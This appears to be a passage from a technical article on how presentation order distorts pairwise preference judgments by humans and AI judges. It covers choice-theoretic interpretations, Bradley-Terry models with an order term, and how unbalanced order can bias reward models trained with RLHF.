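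This rule can't produce a cycle if the data include at least one choice from every finite menu. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. When all three are available, the person can't pick B, because A is there. They can't pick C, because B is there, and they can't pick A, because C is there. But the data include a choice from this menu, so the cycle can't exist.

The argument depends on knowing the choice from all three options. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in pairs, but picks A when all three are available. Because the person sometimes picks A when C is available, C doesn't rank above A, and there is no cycle. With only the three pairwise choices, the same rule gives a cycle. Even with the full data, the result isn't always transitive. In this example, A ranks above B and B above C, but A and C are unranked.

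On pairs, this rule gives the same strict preferences as the both-orders construction. Choices from larger menus can only remove some of these preferences. If the rater in the worked example once picked D from a list of all four replies, D would no longer rank below any of the others. This is because when a person picks an option under any condition the analyst counts as relevant, the rule ranks no other option on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs.

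### What an order-dependent choice might mean

So far, two replies have counted as tied if a rater picks the same position in both orders. But the rater might instead be unable to compare the replies, or might prefer one and make a mistake in one of the orders. Each interpretation leads to a different inference. The last column of the table assumes that mistakes happen because coming first helps a reply and never hurts it.

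| Pattern across both orders | Indifference | Incomplete preference | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins twice | A is better | A is better | A is better |
| First position wins twice | Tied | Unranked | Either could be better |
| Second position wins twice | Tied | Unranked | The assumption is false |

#### Indifference

A tie in the ranking doesn't necessarily mean the rater is indifferent. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) again uses the example of a person who takes the first satisfactory option. Any two satisfactory options look tied, but the person may value one much more than the other. Someone who controlled the order and cared about this person's welfare would still want to put the better option first. A developer who treated two tied replies as equally good would miss that difference.

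*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment with 308 people in which some apparent ties seem to be stable. Twenty-one people revealed a stable ranking that contained ties, and 32 revealed a stable strict ranking. In an analysis that merged people's choices, only 88 of the 308 satisfied the weak axiom. However, nobody had a cycle of three strict preferences, so every violation of transitivity involved at least one apparent tie, as in the changed version of the worked example. This suggests that treating conflicting choices as ties may cause more trouble than strict cycles do.

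Slightly improving one reply can help test for indifference. If B and C are exactly tied, a slightly better version of B should beat C in both orders. If the improved B still loses when it comes second, the rater may be unable to compare the replies, or the order effect may be larger than the improvement.

#### Incomplete preference

Salant and Rubinstein treat display order as one kind of frame, which they define as observable information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Other frames include which option is the default and how long the person has to decide. They rank X above Y if the person picks X over Y in every frame. If the person's choice depends on the frame, they leave the pair unranked.

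This interpretation can make sense of the changed example. A ranks above everything and B ranks above D, while C is unranked against both B and D. This is consistent, because C can be unranked against both even though B ranks above D, whereas if C tied with both, B and D would have to tie too. But the incomplete ranking describes only which options the rater sometimes picks, not how the display order determines the choice between them.

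Such a ranking doesn't always exist. Salant and Rubinstein prove that it does if two conditions hold. First, in each frame, the person chooses the best option according to some strict ranking, which can differ between frames. Second, if the person picks X from each of two menus, whether in the same frame or different ones, they must also pick X from the combined menu in some frame. Pairwise judgments can't establish these conditions, because they also apply to menus of more than two options.

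They also give an example in which no frame-independent ranking explains the choices. A person ranks x above y and y above z, and picks the best option when in a good mood but the worst when in a bad mood. Given all three, this person picks x or z but never y. For a ranking to explain this, x or z would have to rank above y. But in pairs, the person sometimes picks y over x and sometimes picks y over z, so neither can rank above y.

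Even when a ranking exists, a person may clearly prefer one option in a pair that stays unranked. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who notices options in a fixed order and doesn't always have enough attention to evaluate them all. This person picks X over Y in every frame only if X is both better and easier to notice. If the better option is harder to notice, the pair stays unranked. An observer who sees only the resulting relation can't tell which of the two orderings behind it is preference and which is attention.

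#### A mistake in one order

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has a true ranking but that irrelevant details distort the ranking they display. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about which rankings a person with a given true ranking might display. Any true ranking that could have produced all the observed behaviour under this hypothesis remains a candidate. If there are none, the researcher rejects the hypothesis.

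One of their examples, about products highlighted on a website or near a shop's till, applies directly to display order. If highlighting can only help a product, then a product that wins without it must be better. Similarly, if being shown first can only help a reply, then a reply that wins when shown second must be better, while a win when shown first is uninformative.

In the original worked example, when shown second, A beats every other reply, and B and C each beat D. Neither B nor C beats the other when shown second, so either could be better. In the changed example, C and D each beat the other when shown second. Each would have to be better than the other, which is impossible, so the hypothesis is false for this rater.

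Under some assumptions about how people make mistakes, the true preference can even be the opposite of the one reported every time. In another of their examples, a person reports the ranking c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another, putting b above a both times. Suppose that whenever someone reverses two options, they also reverse everything that truly lies between them. The true ranking can't be c, b, a, d, because reversing c and d on the second occasion would then have put a above b. The only candidates are c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, both of which put a above b. In either case, the person swapped only a and b on one occasion and reversed the whole ranking on the other.

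The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Rubinstein and Salant accept this dependence because they consider Bernheim and Rangel's approach too coarse, and the number of pairs it can rank tends to shrink as observations are added. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also argue for using a model of how people choose, but acknowledge that such models have their own problems.

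Bernheim and Rangel allow for mistakes but want separate evidence of them. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. An analyst can disregard that choice because the visitors probably overlooked relevant information. For pairwise judgments, comparable evidence might be a log showing that the rater never scrolled down to the second reply. Without such evidence, there is no reason to think that one order shows the true preference better than the other. Following the majority of choices doesn't help either, since each order contributes one choice. Even with more conditions to compare, the majority could be misleading because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, a person might choose best in an unusual condition.

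It is controversial whether inconsistent choices conceal a true preference. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises behavioural economists for assuming that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context, and calls the underlying model psychologically and philosophically problematic. If a rater forms an opinion only while reading the two replies, the display order may help form that opinion rather than distort an earlier preference. Bernheim no longer agrees with all of his earlier positions, but in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* he still builds on the framework he developed with Rangel, with some reinterpretation.

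### When nobody records the order

An observer who doesn't know the display order can only list the options that a rater sometimes picks from each menu. In the original worked example, the rater sometimes picks B and sometimes picks C when shown those two. In their paper on lists, Rubinstein and Salant show that the observer can still recover the ranking. If the choices from lists satisfy the axioms, the sets of sometimes-chosen options satisfy a version of the weak axiom, so the observer can infer that A ranks first and that B and C are tied. The observer can't infer whether the rater picks the first or the last reply when there is a tie.

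If the display order varies at random, the observer can also measure how often the rater picks each option. Rubinstein and Salant prove that the axioms hold exactly when adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be picked, whatever the probabilities of the different orders.

Their survey of 131 students suggests that people can violate this condition. The students imagined they were editing a law journal and had time to read only three of seven arbitrarily numbered papers. About 39% would have read papers 1, 2 and 3, and 19% would have read the first, middle and last papers. Only 14% would have read paper 5. Adding two papers would put paper 5 in the middle of the list, so more people might read it and choose it. This is only weak evidence, since the students saw one list of seven and never chose a paper to publish. It's also less relevant to pairs, because a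 rater can normally read both replies.

*List-rationalizable choice* (Yildiz, 2016) describes a list-rational person, who goes through the options in a fixed order that exists only in their mind and doesn't have to match the display order. They keep a current favourite and replace it whenever a new option beats it in a direct comparison. The result of that comparison doesn't depend on which option came first, so swapping two replies has no effect on this person's choice. Their pairwise choices can still form any cycle.

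Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the private order is A, B, C, then A beats B but loses to C, so the person picks C when all three are available. In a cycle of three, the last option always wins, because the winner of the first comparison loses to the remaining option. An observer who sees the person pick C from all three can infer that C comes last, but can't tell whether A or B comes first.

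Yildiz turns this kind of inference into a general test. If X is chosen from a menu that includes Y, even though Y beats X in a direct comparison, then X must come after Y in the private order. The same conclusion follows if X beats Y directly and is chosen from a menu without Y, but is not chosen once Y is added. A person's choices fit some private order exactly when these conclusions contain no cycle.

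Pairwise judgments alone can't reveal the private order, because every pattern of pairwise choices is compatible with every possible order. The same is true when choices are probabilistic. In Yildiz's example, a person chooses among two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite, and each recording wins half the time in any pair. If the Debussy comes last in the private order, it faces only the winner of the two Beethoven recordings, so the person picks it 50% of the time and each Beethoven recording 25% of the time. If a Beethoven recording comes last, the person picks that one 50% of the time, even though the pairwise probabilities haven't changed.

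## How can a statistical model separate preference from order?

Showing each pair in both orders and recording only a win or a tie ignores how often raters make each choice. Suppose raters choose reply A over reply B 70% of the time when A comes first and 45% of the time when A comes second. Most raters pick the first reply in either order, so the pair counts as a tie. But A wins 70% of the time when shown first and B only 55%, which suggests a slight preference for A. A statistical model can estimate this preference and the order effect together.

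### The Bradley-Terry model with an order term

In 1977 the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver published a version of the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number for the advantage of coming first. Sports statisticians use the same model for home advantage. If s_i is the score of option i and b is the order term, the log-odds of choosing i over j are

s_i − s_j + b if i comes first, and

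s_i − s_j − b if i comes second.

The sign in front of b changes when i comes second because j is then the first option. A positive b favours the first option, a negative b favours the second, and b = 0 gives the ordinary model. If two options have equal scores, a rater picks the first with probability σ(b), which is 62% for b = 0.5 and 82% for b = 1.5.

For a single pair, adding the two expressions cancels b, so the difference in scores is half the sum of the two log-odds. Subtracting one expression from the other cancels the scores, so b is half the difference between the log-odds. The table shows both values for the raters above and for the earlier ones who chose A 80% and 60% of the time.

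| A chosen when first | A chosen when second | Log-odds in each order | s_A − s_B | b | A chosen if b were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 1.39 and 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 71% |
| 70% | 45% | 0.85 and −0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 58% |

With 100 independent judgments in each order, the estimates in the top row would each have a standard error of about 0.16. The true b could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.81, so estimating the size of an order effect precisely from one pair requires many raters.

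AI judges can provide more information per question because many report a probability instead of only a choice. *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that the probability of choosing i when i comes first and the probability of choosing j when j comes first often don't add up to one. A judge that behaved like the raters in the top row would report 0.80 for A when A comes first and 0.40 for B when B comes first, which add up to 1.20. The same formulas turn those two numbers into a score difference and an order term.

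With more than two options, researchers estimate all the scores and b together by maximum likelihood. The loss for one judgment is

loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected + a·b),

where a is 1 if the chosen option came first and −1 if it came second. At the best fit, the model's expected number of wins for each option equals the actual number, and its expected number of wins for the first position does too. Standard software can do this. For example, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a package with an optional "home advantage" term.

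However, the data must include a. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *OSCAR* that relabelling the preferred response as A would erase the information about position. A dataset that lists only "chosen" and "rejected" responses also lacks this information.

One pair of options can't test the model, because two unknowns (the score difference and the order effect b) can always reproduce two win rates. Comparing every pair among three options in both orders gives six win rates, and the model has only three unknowns (two score differences and b), so it can fail to fit.

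### When can the data separate scores from order?

The comparisons form a graph, with a point for each option and a line between any two options that a rater compared. In *DIAL*, Cai and colleagues prove that the win rates determine both the scores and b if and only if this graph is connected (a chain of comparisons links every option to every other) and contains a loop whose signed order sum isn't zero.

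To find the signed order sum, go around the loop and, at each step from option i to option j, count +1 if i came first in that comparison and −1 if i came second. At the same time, add up the log-odds of choosing i over j. Each option's score enters this total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores cancel:

sum of log-odds around the loop = b × signed order sum.

If the signed order sum isn't zero, dividing by it gives b. Subtracting b from the log-odds then leaves the score differences.

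The simplest such loop is a pair that raters saw in both orders. The step from A to B uses the judgments in which A came first, and the step back from B to A uses those in which B came first. Each step counts +1, for a sum of 2. For the raters in the top row of the table, the log-odds are 1.39 for A over B and −0.41 for B over A. Dividing their total, 0.98, by 2 gives a b of 0.49, as before.

A model can separate preference from order even if raters see each pair in only one order. Suppose A has a score of 1, B 0.5 and C 0, and the order effect b is 0.5. Raters see A before B, B before C, and C before A, so the log-odds in favour of the first reply are 1, 1 and −0.5. Adding these cancels the scores and leaves 3b = 1.5, so b is 0.5. Any triangle of comparisons works, whatever the order within each pair. If raters see a pair in the opposite order, we subtract its log-odds instead of adding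 them, and the scores still cancel. The total is then b multiplied by the sum of three numbers that are each +1 or −1, and that sum can't be zero.

But this shortcut relies on each reply having a single score. If the first reply wins 73% of the time in each of those three comparisons, the model gives all three replies equal scores and estimates b as 1. A rater unaffected by order who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A at that rate would produce the same data. Swapping the order within each pair would distinguish the two cases, because the winners would reverse only if there were an order effect.

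#### A design that cannot work

Suppose a developer compares new models only with old ones and always puts the new model's reply first. The log-odds of choosing the new reply are then s_new − s_old + b in every comparison, so quite different values of s_new − s_old and b fit the data equally well.

| New model's score | Old model's score | b | New reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
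| 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 73% |

The new model could be better than the old one, equally good or worse, and collecting more judgments of the same kind wouldn't settle which. A loop of comparisons through two new and two old models alternates between steps from the reply shown first and steps from the reply shown second. If the former count as +1 and the latter as −1, the loop's signed order sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the order effect cancels. It cancels in longer loops in the same way.

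The developer can still use these data to rank the new models among themselves, because each had the same advantage against the same opponents. To compare new models with old ones, the developer could swap the order of some pairs. Under the statistical model, comparing two new models with each other would also be enough, because those two and an old model that both have faced form a triangle.

A chain of releases can be worse, because the graph has no loops if a developer compares each version only with the one before it and always puts the newer version first. If six successive versions are equally good and b is 0.5, each version beats its predecessor 62% of the time. A model without an order term adds up these five advantages and predicts that the latest version would beat the original 92% of the time.

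#### Why reply length is harder to separate

A reply can come first in one comparison and second in another, but its length stays the same. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as a result, a model with a term for length can raise the scores of long replies and lower the length term to match without changing any prediction. We therefore can't tell from the data whether a judge likes long replies because they are better or because they are long.

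Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of comparisons by AI judges. In every set, all the values they tried for the length term fitted the data equally well once the scores had adjusted. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but the extra comparisons gave no information about the length term. It helped to write the same content in a short and a long version and give both a single quality score. This helps separate length from quality, much as swapping the order of the options helps separate order from preference, but it also assumes that the two versions are equally good.

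### Why averaging the two orders is a different correction

A common alternative is to show each pair in both orders, average the two choice probabilities, and fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the averages. Averaging removes any overall bias towards one position, so two equally good replies each get 50%. However, it makes real differences look smaller.

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 3, 1.5 and 0, and b is 1.5. Within each pair, each item comes first in half of the comparisons.

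| Pair | Better reply chosen when first | When second | Average | Log-odds of the average | True score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95.3% | 50.0% | 72.6% | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| B and C | 95.3% | 50.0% | 72.6% | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| A and C | 98.9% | 81.8% | 90.3% | 2.23 | 3 |

In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add along a chain, so the log-odds for A over C would have to be 1.95. The averaged data give 2.23, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. Cai and colleagues prove that this mismatch occurs for almost any scores whenever b isn't zero and raters have compared three options with one another.

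The order-term model averages the log-odds instead of the probabilities. The log-odds that A beats B are 3 when A comes first and 0 when A comes second, which average 1.5. For A and C they are 4.5 and 1.5, which average 3. Averaging probabilities gives a different result because probability is not a linear function of log-odds. When A comes first, the extra 1.5 raises its chance of beating B from 82% to 95%. When A comes second, losing 1.5 lowers the chance from 82% to 50%. The loss is larger than the gain, so the average of the two probabilities is below 82%.

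How much this matters depends on the size of b and on the purpose of the scores. For the raters who chose A 80% of the time in one order and 60% in the other, averaging the two rates gives a difference of 0.85 instead of 0.90, a small error. When both orders are equally common and b is small, the error grows roughly with the square of b. If A had always come first, the error would have been b.

Averaging also keeps the direction of every preference, because under the model an option's averaged probability of being chosen is above 50% exactly when its score is higher than the other option's. If raters judge every pair equally often in both orders, averaging keeps the overall ranking too, since an option with a higher score has a higher average win rate. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which fits utilities to the choices of language models, reports that averaging over both orders made predictions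 of held-out choices markedly more accurate. Averaging may therefore be enough for a researcher who needs only a ranking from one judge.

#### Comparing judges with different order effects

Averaging over the two presentation orders does more harm when researchers combine several judges, because it most weakens the apparent preferences of judges with strong order effects. Liu and colleagues study models that give each AI judge a sensitivity, a number that multiplies the difference between two items' scores. A judge with low sensitivity responds little to quality, so researchers may give it less weight or drop it.

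Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good replies with probability P₁ and the second with probability P₂, and let D = P₁ − P₂. Liu and colleagues show that if the model has no order term, averaging or balancing the orders multiplies the judge's fitted sensitivity by approximately 1 − D² when the replies are close in quality. A judge that picks the first reply 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its fitted sensitivity is about 36% of the true value. It therefore seems worse at recognising quality than an unbiased judge, even if quality affects its choices just as strongly on the log-odds scale.

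They tested this prediction on comparisons they hadn't used to estimate the order effects. For the 15 of 18 judges with usable estimates, the actual shrinkage closely matched the prediction, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Averaging matched pairs caused little shrinkage for most judges (the median was 7%), but Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity was only 54% of its value in a model with an order term.

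Across four datasets with 65,208 judgments in total, adding an order term for each judge reduced the average loss on held-out judgments by 14% to 23%. In three of the datasets, it also changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity. On MT-Bench, adding order terms moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, where human voters also ranked it. This is a modest change, since the other four chatbots kept their ranks and predictions of the human votes improved by only about 1.5%.

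An order term can't recover a preference that barely affects a judge's choices. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first reply in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs. In the test on held-out comparisons, its estimated sensitivity was zero even with an order term.

### Order terms for 21 AI judges

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, showing each one every pair of replies in both orders. The replies came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, three collections that also contain human votes. The researchers fitted separate scores and a separate b for each judge. The values of b varied widely, with some judges favouring the first reply and others the second.

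To test whether the order terms were useful, the researchers took the five judges whose verdicts changed most often under swapping and unbalanced the data, keeping every judgment in one order but only 5% of the swapped ones. A model that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human votes, while the models with order terms remained stable. They then added eight artificial judges that picked the first reply 90% of the time regardless of content. The pooled model got even worse, as did a version of *DIAL* without order terms, while the versions with order terms again changed little.

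This is good evidence that an order term protects against unbalanced data, but the test is severe, and balanced data would need less correction. Xu and colleagues had each AI judge compare 30 short answers in both orders and estimated an order term equivalent to b. The third column of the table gives this term as a probability.

| AI judge | Order term | First of two equal answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
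| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | +0.01 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 72% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | +1.42 | 81% |

Claude-Sonnet-4.6 strongly favored one position, yet an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to its judgments still identified all five of the best answers. The two orders were balanced, and the best answers were clearly better than the rest. The samples were small, with two to five sets of answers for each judge in the table.

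GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer here but the first in the tests by Mikhailov and colleagues described earlier. An order term estimated on one task is therefore a poor guide to the same judge's behaviour on another. It is safer to re-estimate the term from each new set of judgments.

#### From AI judges to human preferences

Removing an AI judge's order effect doesn't make its preferences match people's, so *DIAL* then extracts the pattern of scores the judges share and adjusts it using a small number of human votes. In the simplest version, the human votes determine only one number, which stretches, shrinks or reverses the shared scores. This takes far fewer votes than estimating a separate score for every chatbot. With human votes alone, it took 800 votes to reliably get finite scores for all 20 chatbots on Chatbot Arena.

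In a simulation with 200 or fewer human votes, this method produced a ranking with a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true ranking, compared with 0.75 using human votes alone. However, the simulation favoured the method by giving the simulated people the same preferences as the judges' consensus, which real people may not share. For non-English prompts on Chatbot Arena, a statistical test rejected the consensus drawn from all prompts in every trial where the researchers could apply the test. Another version of *DIAL* guards against such a mismatch by letting the human votes reshape the consensus.

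The human part of the model has no order term, and the researchers also use it to build the human rankings they test their results against. If voters favoured one side and the replies weren't balanced between sides, both the estimates and the test would contain the same error.

PandaLM is the most likely place for such an error, because its original display order is one-sided. If its human annotators saw that order too, the researchers could still have estimated an order term for them, since the votes covered all ten pairs of its five models, and these pairs form many triangles. But with only 842 decisive votes, the estimate would be rough, and would depend on people's preferences fitting a single set of scores.

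### What a single order term misses

The basic model assumes that the order effect, b, is the same for every rater and every pair. If raters differ, their order effects can cancel in the totals and still distort the scores. Suppose b is 1.5 for half the raters and −1.5 for the other half. Together they choose A equally often in either order, so the estimated b is zero. But for two replies whose scores differ by 1.5, the pooled choices give a difference of only 0.98, the same as averaging the two orders would give.

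Giving each rater a separate order term solves this problem if there are enough judgments per rater, but otherwise the estimates may be mostly noise. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses one order term that all AI judges share, plus a deviation for each judge. Such a model can pull the estimate for a judge with little data towards the shared value. The same approach could suit human raters, many of whom contribute only a few judgments.

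#### Effects that vary between pairs

Order effects can also differ from pair to pair. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 showed almost no overall preference for either position, but swapping the replies changed 18% of its verdicts. For such a judge, a single order term b would be close to zero and would miss most of the order effects.

Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose b varied at random between pairs, while their model still assumed a single b for each judge. As the standard deviation of this variation rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between the estimated and true human scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. However, the variation averaged zero for each judge and was unrelated to the options' quality. Variation that consistently favoured certain options would be harder to overcome.

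Showing every pair in both orders gives much better protection. The average of the two log-odds equals the score difference, however large the order effect is for that pair, so a researcher can give each pair its own order term. Ten options give 45 pairs and 90 win rates, compared with 54 unknowns (nine score differences and 45 order terms), so the researcher can still test whether the model fits. Separate order terms aren't possible with triangles of pairs that raters saw in only one order, because calculating b from a triangle assumes that b is the same on all three sides.

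#### Effects that depend on quality

In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, AI judges tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. One way to model this is to let the order term depend on the average score of the two options, so that it becomes b₀ + b₁(s_i + s_j)/2. If i comes first, the log-odds of choosing it are then

(1 + b₁/2)s_i − (1 − b₁/2)s_j + b₀.

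If b₁ is 0.4, each point of score counts for 1.2 in first place and 0.8 in second. Coming first therefore helps a good option and hurts a poor one. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) also extends the Bradley-Terry model to order effects that vary with the strength of the options.

In the basic model, a constant b changes choices most when the two options are close in quality. *Utility Engineering* finds that language models' order effects are concentrated in pairs where their preference is weak, and interprets choosing "A" in both orders as a learned way to express indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. Since the basic model predicts the same concentration, it is weak evidence that the models learned such a strategy.

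### When position changes an option's value

In all the models so far, each option has one score, and order is a disturbance added to it. Tserenjigmid (2021), in *The Order-Dependent Luce Model*, instead lets an option's utility depend on its position. The starting point is R. Duncan Luce's model, which extends Bradley-Terry to menus of any size by making the probability of choosing an option proportional to its utility. In Tserenjigmid's version, option i has utility u(i, 1) in first place, u(i, 2) in second place, and so on. For a pair with i first,

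P(i over j) = u(i, 1) / [u(i, 1) + u(j, 2)].

The general model becomes the Bradley-Terry model with an order term if each utility is the option's own value multiplied by a weight for its position. The value of i is then exp(s_i), and b is the log of the ratio of the first position's weight to the second's. The general model also allows some options to gain more than others from coming first. For example, a reply with a striking opening might gain a lot, while a plain but accurate one might do better after a reply whose mistakes it exposes.

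Suppose the utilities of two replies are as follows.

| Reply | Utility in first place | Utility in second place |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |

Raters choose A with probability 4/7 (57%) when it comes first and 1/3 (33%) when it comes second. The Bradley-Terry formulas give an order term b of 0.49 and a score for B that is 0.20 higher than A's. In general, the score they give an option is the average of its log-utilities in the two positions. The order term for a pair is the average of its two options' gains in log-utility from coming first, so it varies between pairs.

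However, it is less clear that this averaged score is a preference. A is worth more than B when each is shown first but less when each is shown second, and raters always see replies in some position. If position only distracts raters, averaging over the two positions reasonably cancels the distraction. But if position changes how much a reply helps the reader, "Which reply is better?" may have no answer without a specified order.

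*Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) adds an amount v to an option's utility u when the option is framed, for instance by being highlighted. If coming first is such a frame and v is the same for every option, position matters most when both options are poor. With v = 1, the first of two options worth 1 each wins 67% of the time, but the first of two options worth 10 each wins only 52% of the time. A constant v can't explain Yin and colleagues' finding that the first position helped good options and hurt poor ones. For that, v would have to differ between options and be negative for some.

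The flexibility of the order-dependent Luce model makes a good fit hard to interpret. *Essays in Behavioral Decision Theory* (Tserenjigmid, 2016), which contains an earlier version of the work, applied the model to a classic experiment by Amos Tversky on three gambles. People chose x over y 67.5% of the time, y over z 65% of the time, and z over x 64% of the time, which is a cycle. The model reproduces these figures exactly if the gambles have the fixed order y, z, x, but z must then be worth almost seven times as much in first place as in second. With suitable utilities, the model can also reproduce any three such percentages, so the fit is no evidence that order caused the cycle.

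Larger menus do test the model. Its central axiom is that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same as long as neither changes position. For example, removing the last of three options shouldn't affect the odds between the first two, but removing the first option might, because the other two then move up.

Tserenjigmid uses this to infer an order that nobody recorded. If removing C leaves the odds of choosing A over B unchanged, C probably came after both. The method needs choices from menus of three and an order that stays fixed, so it can't recover missing display orders from pairwise judgments.

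## What does a reward model learn from order-sensitive judgments?

A standard reward model has no term for presentation order. It is trained only on prompts, chosen replies and rejected replies, so it can fit each choice using only the text of the two replies. If a reply won partly because it came first, that advantage becomes part of its score.

### How an unbalanced order becomes a false reward

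Suppose replies A and B are equally good, and raters choose whichever comes first 60% of the time. If A comes first in 80% of comparisons, its win rate is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

If each reply comes first equally often, A wins 50% of the time. The table shows the score difference a Bradley-Terry model would fit in each case.

| Comparisons with A first | A's win rate | Fitted score difference |
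|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 |

Collecting more judgments makes this error look more like a real preference. A 56% win rate could easily be chance with 100 judgments, but with 10,000 the standard error is half a percentage point, and A seems clearly better than B.

The error also spreads to other replies, because a reward model generalises from features of the text. Suppose a developer compares a new chatbot with an old one and usually puts the new one's reply first. If the new chatbot writes more bulleted lists, lists will come first more often and win more often than they should. The reward model then learns to give lists higher scores, even in replies to new prompts. The same would happen with a cheerful tone or any other trait more common in the first position.

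Reinforcement learning can magnify a small false reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the algebra for a different bias, in which stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. If the bias raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, it adds about 0.12 to the fitted score difference. In theory, the best language model for a given reward r produces each reply y with a probability proportional to

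π(y) × exp(r(y) / λ),

where π(y) is the reply's probability before reinforcement learning and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A false score difference Δr therefore multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(Δr / λ). In the 56% example, with λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 11. If A and B were equally likely before, the model would now produce A about 11 times as often as B. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis to test, not a measurement.

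### Four ways to collect judgments

A developer can prevent the false reward by balancing the presentation order, but balanced designs differ in cost and in what they can detect.

| Design | Judgments per pair | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 1 | Usually nothing about order |
| Random order | 1 | The average lean towards one position |
| Both orders, same rater | 2 | The average lean, and which verdicts change |
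| Both orders, different raters | 2 | The average lean, but changed verdicts may reflect disagreement |

Always showing the chatbots in the same order, such as the new one first, leaves the order effect in the scores. A statistical model with an order term can remove that effect only if the comparisons form suitable loops, as the previous section explained.

Randomizing the order requires no extra judgments, only software that shuffles the replies and records where each one appeared. In 1,000 comparisons of A and B, A would come first about 500 times, give or take 16, so any advantage from position would nearly cancel out. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges each ranked five replies. Depending on its position, a reply was ranked best between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected without an order effect. Although these differences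 were small, the researchers shuffled the replies separately for every judgment. Shuffling can't show which individual verdicts would have changed in the other order.

Showing both orders to the same rater does reveal this, but it doubles the cost or halves the number of different pairs. The rater may also remember the first verdict and repeat it. Separate queries to an AI judge avoid this memory problem, so the design is much more practical for AI judges than for people.

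Using a different rater for each order avoids the memory problem but makes a split verdict harder to interpret. Suppose half the raters prefer A and half prefer B, regardless of order. Two randomly chosen raters will then disagree half the time, even though order has no effect. The first position will win as often as the second, so subtracting one rate from the other still correctly gives an average order effect of zero.

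Ignoring wait times and the effects of repeated reading, judging each pair in both orders can be a good way to measure the average effect of order. With 1,000 judgments in random order, the estimated change in a reply's chance of winning when its position changes has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the same 1,000 judgments cover 500 pairs in both orders, and 30% of the pairs split (a different reply wins in each order), the standard error is about 2.4 points. Using both orders gives the more precise estimate whenever fewer than half the pairs split. But the analysis must treat each pair as one observation. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of AI-generated research ideas, warns that counting the two verdicts as independent would double the apparent sample size.

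For training a reward model, a wider variety of pairs may be more useful than a precise estimate of the order effect. A sensible compromise is to randomise the order of every pair and repeat a small share of the comparisons with the replies swapped, as *PARIKSHA* did.

### What to do with a split verdict

When the two orders lead to opposite verdicts, a common rule is to count the pair as a tie and give each reply half a win. This produces the same win rates as averaging the two orders, so it also shrinks the fitted score differences.

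Another option is to discard the split pairs. *What Proves You Wrong* fits a Bradley-Terry model only to pairs with the same winner in both orders. Take the raters who choose A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. A wins twice in 48% of cases and B in 8%, which leaves six wins for A to every win for B and a fitted score difference of log 6, or 1.79. That is twice the 0.90 from the model with an order term, and the same doubling occurs for every pair. If d is the true score difference, b is the order term and the two verdicts are independent, then

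P(A twice) / P(B twice) = exp(d + b) × exp(d − b) = exp(2d).

The order term cancels, so discarding splits preserves the ranking but makes every preference look twice as strong. In reinforcement learning, doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty weight λ. A developer who discards splits may therefore need a larger λ to get the same result.

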